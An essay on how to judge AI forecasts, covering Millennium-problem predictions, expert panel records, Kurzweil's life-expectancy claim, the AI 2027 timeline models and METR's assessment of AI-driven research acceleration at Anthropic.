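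Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, this rule gives a 9% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. Up to 2030, the median expert gave AI about the same chance of producing or helping with a solution as the rule gives for *anyone* producing one. A forecaster who expected AI to become much better at mathematics should have given probabilities well above these figures.

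According to Quanta Magazine, a series of results since 2013 had also led mathematicians to suspect that the Navier–Stokes equations might break down. In January 2025, the chief executive of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. People with high forecasts often cited his remark, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the Millennium problems.

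DeepMind's chief executive was nearly right about the date, although a different company, OpenAI, got the result first. OpenAI's agents had been working on several Millennium problems when they unexpectedly settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The company then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. Even a forecaster inside OpenAI would have had trouble predicting which problem would be solved, but the panel only had to consider whether any of them would be.

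The 10% forecast may still receive an excellent score. Under the panel's rules, the answer is "no" unless the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI found the solution or that its human authors testified to substantial help from AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and it took more than seven years to award the only one so far. The rules require only a report, not a prize, but if no report appears before the end of 2027, the 10% forecast will score 0.01 instead of 0.81. Many people with low forecasts gave the waiting period as a reason, so their answers reflect doubts about both AI and the Clay Institute's speed.

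If humans did part of the work, three of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and notes that the paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, disputes how OpenAI arrived at its method. But according to Scientific American, he and Alpöge also used an OpenAI coding tool throughout their work. The magazine also reports that OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. OpenAI's solution has an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official wording allows.

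Stricter wording leads to later forecasts. A question opened by Metaculus (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030.

### A question the panel's organisers misreported

The institute also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels, outperforms every freelance software engineer and does years of research in months or less. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

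But the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not that probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance of winning.

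After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute can still score this forecast in 2030, but readers can't tell from it how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. He thought most company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

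Much of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, a panel he belongs to. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

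AI systems reached or came close to some year-end forecasts before the survey collecting them had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from April 20 to May 11, that asked for the longest software task an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

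Another quick miss is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it appears. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a commenter noted that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The test's operators also keep changing the problems, and a high score on one set counts even if later scores are lower. With so few problems, an easy set could be enough to reach the forecast score.

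Researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem, around 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. He says anyone who followed that rule would have done fairly well. But if longer forecasts slip in the same proportion, something promised in five years could take 15. Leaders' claims also tend to be much vaguer than the panel's. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A grader could call that a narrow miss or a complete failure,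 depending on what counts as intelligence.

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. She reviewed these forecasts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
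| --- | --- | --- |
| Video games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a skilled *Slay the Spire 2* player: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a 100-guest wedding: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: not yet | Make a festival-quality short film: not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not yet |
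| Mathematics | Solve the olympiad's hardest problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August it had completed perhaps three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She may still turn out to have been well calibrated over the whole year, even though AI improved at mathematics much faster than she expected.

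Her grades also involve judgement. The two AI models she used to help with the grading scored the party differently. She counted the mathematics paper as done in spirit because AI had found proofs of open problems, although several people doubted that it could write them up well enough for a journal.

### What such short records can show

These forecasts are less independent than they look. Nearly all of them cover the same few years, when AI progress sped up, and better models improve many scores at once. Anyone who tended to expect fast progress would have done well on most of them. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it made his forecasts too low on several questions at once.

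Scoring long-range questions early also biases the results. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2026, but it can't be ruled false until 2040. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 such events a 60% chance. If five happen in the first year, those five will be the only results so far, and the panel will seem too cautious. The 40 or so events that never happen will be counted only at the deadline. Many of Todd's examples are targets that AI reached months or years ahead of time, so they overstate how badly forecasters did. The AI Digest survey and most of the tournament's 38 resolved questions are better evidence, because the dates they covered have now passed.

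The samples aren't representative either. AI Digest's respondents mostly came from its own audience and expected rapid progress. The institute chose LEAP's experts more carefully, looking for prominent people whom policymakers might consult. But people who think AI matters may be more willing to answer a survey every month. This bias would probably raise their forecasts, so it can't explain why they underestimated AI, but it makes it risky to treat their median as the opinion of experts in general.

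A more direct test of long-range forecasts is whether they are compatible with one another. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. If two people's ranges for the same question don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong. Carlini found so little overlap that at most half of the ranges could be right. He could therefore show, without waiting for the answers, that his readers were overconfident.

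### Why effects on society were harder to forecast

Epoch thinks the AI Digest respondents did worse at predicting AI's real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. AI companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, but nobody measures most social effects as often or as precisely.

Sometimes even the current value of what is being forecast is uncertain. The institute gave LEAP's participants a starting figure of 2% when it asked them to forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist. A later version of the same research put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. According to Todd, most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. If these figures all use the same measure, forecasters overestimated the growth, expecting use to double when it rose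 by about 40%, but underestimated the level because their starting figure was too low.

Social effects also depend on what people do with the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected driverless taxis to have less than 7% of the American ride-hailing market in 2027, because companies must expand city by city and deal with new regulations each time. The share of people who name technology as the country's most important problem can stay about the same even as people become more worried about AI, because they have to rank technology above every other problem to name it.

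But the gap in accuracy between benchmark and revenue forecasts is smaller than it appears in the AI Digest results. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can look. On Cybench, respondents expected AI to fail on 38% of the tasks and it failed on 18%, so they overestimated the failure rate by a factor of 2.1. Their revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9.

Forecasters also got some social effects right. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. Someone who assumed that nothing would change would also have been right, so this success is weak evidence that these forecasters will know when to expect a large effect.

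## How to judge a forecast before its date arrives

People who disagreed about the long-range future of AI were about equally accurate about the next year or two, so their short-term records are little help in choosing between them. Anyone who has to act now also needs to examine the forecast itself. A reader can find most of the faults that spoiled past forecasts by asking seven questions.

1. What outcome would count against it, and when? A forecaster who hasn't committed to both can reinterpret her claim once she knows what happened.
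2. What mechanism links the measured quantity to the predicted result? Patrick Dixon was right that phone lines would get cheaper, but that didn't lead households to install many of them.
3. Does it differ from a simple baseline, and why? If it doesn't, the forecaster has added nothing to the trend. If it does, she needs a good reason, because simple rules have beaten many experts.
4. Does its uncertainty widen with the horizon? Small errors about a rate of change accumulate, so nobody should be as sure about 2050 as about next year.
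5. Has the forecaster revised in both directions and explained why? New evidence should sometimes favour an earlier date and sometimes a later one.
6. Can others inspect the evidence? Katja Grace found the misread column in Armstrong and Sotala's study because she could look at their data.
7. What does the forecaster gain from being believed? A gain doesn't make the forecast false, but it is a reason to rely on her evidence more than on her word.

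If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today but already expects to say 40% next month, she should say 40% now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that she keeps ignoring something. A predicted date, however, can keep moving later without any such mistake. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always 13.5 years, so her predicted date should move one year later for every year that passes without the event.

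### Kurzweil on life expectancy

In 2001, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2011 life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. He was extrapolating from a very short series of numbers. By his estimate, the yearly gain was a few days in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks in the nineteenth and almost half a year in 2001. According to Luu, he later explained that he meant the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth. Someone with 30 years left would then have more than 30 left a year later, and would get no closer to dying of old age while this continued.

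The forecast had a number and a deadline, and it failed because American life expectancy at birth rose by less than two years over the decade. But a reader in 2001 could have found good reasons to doubt the forecast.

His own figures didn't support his date. If the gain of two weeks a year describes 1900, the end of the nineteenth century, the later growth is as fast as his figures allow. The yearly gain then rose from 0.038 years in 1900 to 0.5 in 2001, doubling about every 27 years. At that rate, it would double again around 2028. To double by 2011, it had to grow 2.7 times as fast, and he gave no measurement showing that it had begun to.

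The half-year was also rounded up from much lower figures. The table repeats the calculation with the gains that Luu gives for the time.

| Yearly gain in 2001 | When it would reach one year per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 years (Kurzweil) | 2028 |
| 0.3 years (world) | 2060 |
| 0.2 years (United States) | about 2100 |
| 0.1 years (longer-lived groups) | about 2240 |

Even these dates are generous. Luu points out that life expectancy since 1950 follows a nearly straight line that flattens slightly, and that Kurzweil, who usually plotted such data, chose a few numbers instead.

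Kurzweil's proposed mechanism was also weak. He expected the extra years to come from genomics, better drug design and cloning people's own organs and tissues, but those methods had not produced the past gains, many of which came from saving children. If one baby in ten dies at birth and everyone else lives to 70, life expectancy is 63. Saving all the babies raises it to 70, but that gain can happen only once, and it adds nothing to the years a 50-year-old has left.

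He gave no range of dates, and his later move to 2029 weakened the forecast further, because it postponed the date by 18 years over a period of 15. A constant yearly chance would justify postponing it by only one year per year, and his forecast had assumed a rising chance. He also sold books and health supplements to people who hoped to live long enough to benefit. To his credit, he published his figures, so anyone could compare them with official life tables.

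### An AI researcher by the end of 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. The forecasters work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. By their definition, such an AI exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

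The deadline is clear, but the outcome will be hard to observe. No company has to choose between people and AI, since it can use both together. It might keep hiring researchers after AI had overtaken them, either to supervise the AI or because a mixed team did even better. Outsiders would mostly have to rely on what the company told them about its unreleased models.

The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which makes it a conditional prediction in Popper's sense. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, during METR's review of Anthropic, the company's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. If the leading companies each delayed one model by two months and no superhuman researcher arrived by the end of 2027, the forecasters could say that the delays had broken the condition, while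 their critics could say that the forecast was wrong. Lifland and his co-authors want a pause, so if they persuade people, nobody will find out whether they were right. They could reduce the problem by stating now how long a delay would void the forecast.

### The original model and its critic

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the calculations behind the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, in unusual detail. The calculations estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

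One method extended METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. It began at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubled in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% of their weight to a curve on which each further doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user showed how little the starting point mattered by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*. That requires about 36 extra doublings, but on this curve 36 doublings take only 44 months. In the full simulation, which also included slower curves, the most likely arrival date was still 2026 and the median was 2035.

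An approximation can fail for the distant future and still be useful for the near future, as titotal acknowledged. The harder problem was choosing the approximation, because with only 11 data points, titotal could fit two accelerating curves almost equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

There were also simpler mistakes. A widely shared graph did not come from the model, and its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, when the model used 10%. In another part of the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves.

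Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, admitted that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments. They disagreed that the model was useless, replying that many factors that affect AI progress have no good data and that leaving them out would also be a guess. They still thought theirs was the best model available and that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their updated medians were 2029 and 2030, with about a 25 to 40% chance by the end of 2027.

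*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's critique but objects that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That objection is fair for a model meant to show what is possible. But a model can be the best available and still be too unreliable to predict a date, and the elaborate simulation made the forecasters' guesses look more like measurements than they were.

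### How the dates moved

While the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an explosion in AI ability moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group replaced its model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

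The new milestone was an "automated coder", which exists when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table gives the two forecasters' medians for it.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

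In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the change to new data. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Others can check the first two reasons, which are measurements, but the third is his opinion.

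By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had found a way to reduce their dependence on the time horizon. They estimated how many times faster AI makes a software engineer, and called this the uplift. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The time left is then

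5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. A reader doesn't have to wait until then to check this. On these figures the uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November.

Uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, but a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030, two years later.

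The August forecasts did widen with the horizon. Lifland gave a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, so he would have much more trouble explaining a long delay.

This record is better than Kurzweil's. The group moved its dates later and then earlier, and gave its reasons each time. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates aren't strong evidence of bias, since such a run would happen fairly often by chance. But Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the speed-up.

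Forecasters can guard against reacting too late by naming in advance the evidence that would change their minds. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain in labour very unlikely, but its author promised to shorten his timelines radically if he came to believe in it.

### From METR's estimate to a date

The biggest reason for the November forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

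Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One simple way to get this number is to assume that the causes multiply one another, so that AI's share applies to the exponent:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The result is only 1.2 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 2.4 with a figure of 3. If AI accounts for half of a twofold speed-up, the result is 1.4.

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If computing power stayed fixed and progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, AI would have to multiply that output by 1.7², or almost 3.

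In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Projected date |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
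| Extending recent gains in "research taste" along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all five methods rely at least partly on information from one company. The February date is the weakest. If fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs had a speed-up of 1.7 or more, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 could pass the filter, and those runs come from the part of the model its makers had considered least likely. When the makers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

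The straight line is more persuasive because it doesn't assume that AI will speed up research any further. It depends instead on research taste, roughly the ability to choose ideas and experiments that will work. METR's figure measures progress on tasks that are easy to grade, which don't include choosing what to study. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. A company can double its speed with very good AI assistants and still need people to direct them.

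Thomas Kwa of METR provided a useful baseline in February 2026 by reducing the AI Futures model to eight parameters. His simpler model forecast that AI research would reach 99% automation in about 2032. The November forecast, for a slightly different milestone, is about five years earlier, mostly because of evidence that AI progress has sped up since February. The case for 2027 is much weaker if that speed-up was smaller than METR thinks or doesn't last.

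### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Few people can check the most important number in the AI Futures Project's model, although anyone can change the model's settings on its website. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the public version.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That may be a good reason to keep them secret, but it doesn't help readers judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

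The public evidence can be read in more than one way. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Rodriguez describes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord noted that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. AI's contribution would then be 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3, the top of the range the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

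Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that the scores Ord had analysed were only the main evidence Anthropic had let METR publish, not METR's main evidence overall. METR says the unpublished material made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. His check makes it more likely that Anthropic's progress sped up, but public scores can't show how much of the speed-up was caused by AI.

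The evidence from staff is weaker. Infobae reports that in informal Slack polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

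NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers didn't fully agree among themselves either, though the group stood by its estimate. A reader who trusts METR's judgement has a good reason to take the 2027 forecast seriously, but the only other things to go on are Ord's 1.4, Tadepalli's check and an 80% figure that no outsider can reproduce.

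A forecaster's motives don't settle whether a forecast is well grounded. The AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario set in 2027 and wants governments and companies to act on it. Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the team mentions a connection to a fund that had invested in Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but KSL notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving quickly.

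But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic. The company had promised to take serious security measures before AI let it make two years of progress in one, and had reported in August that it hadn't reached that threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and that Anthropic has since told investors it has passed that threshold. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have avoided inviting METR in.

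Mowshowitz saw much the same public evidence as the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Neither the seven questions nor the outcome can show whether 40% or 60% is the better estimate. A 40% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.36 if the researcher arrives that year and 0.16 if it doesn't, and a 60% forecast will have the reverse.

### Wrong forecasts that pass and right ones that fail

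Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, does well on most of these questions because it gave a wide range of dates and stated its assumptions. But one of those assumptions was badly wrong. A later assessment, quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's self-grading, found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had expected the efficiency of AI methods to improve by 30% a year when it improved by about 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year gives a 3.7-fold gain, while 200% a year gives a 243-fold gain.

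Her figure came mainly from one paper on how much less computing it took to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. A reader who asked about the mechanism would have learned that image recognition might be a poor guide to AI in general, but not whether the true rate was higher or lower. A careful reader could still have accepted 30% for lack of a better estimate.

Microsoft's memos of the 1990s have the opposite problem. Luu thought them uncannily accurate, but they gave few dates, stated no probabilities and relied on knowledge that outsiders couldn't check. Their writers also had a strong incentive to persuade their colleagues. An outsider who saw the memos in 1995 would have had good reason to withhold judgement, and would have missed a very good forecast. Even if she had believed the memos, she would have had no date to plan around and wouldn't have known whether to act that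 year or ten years later.
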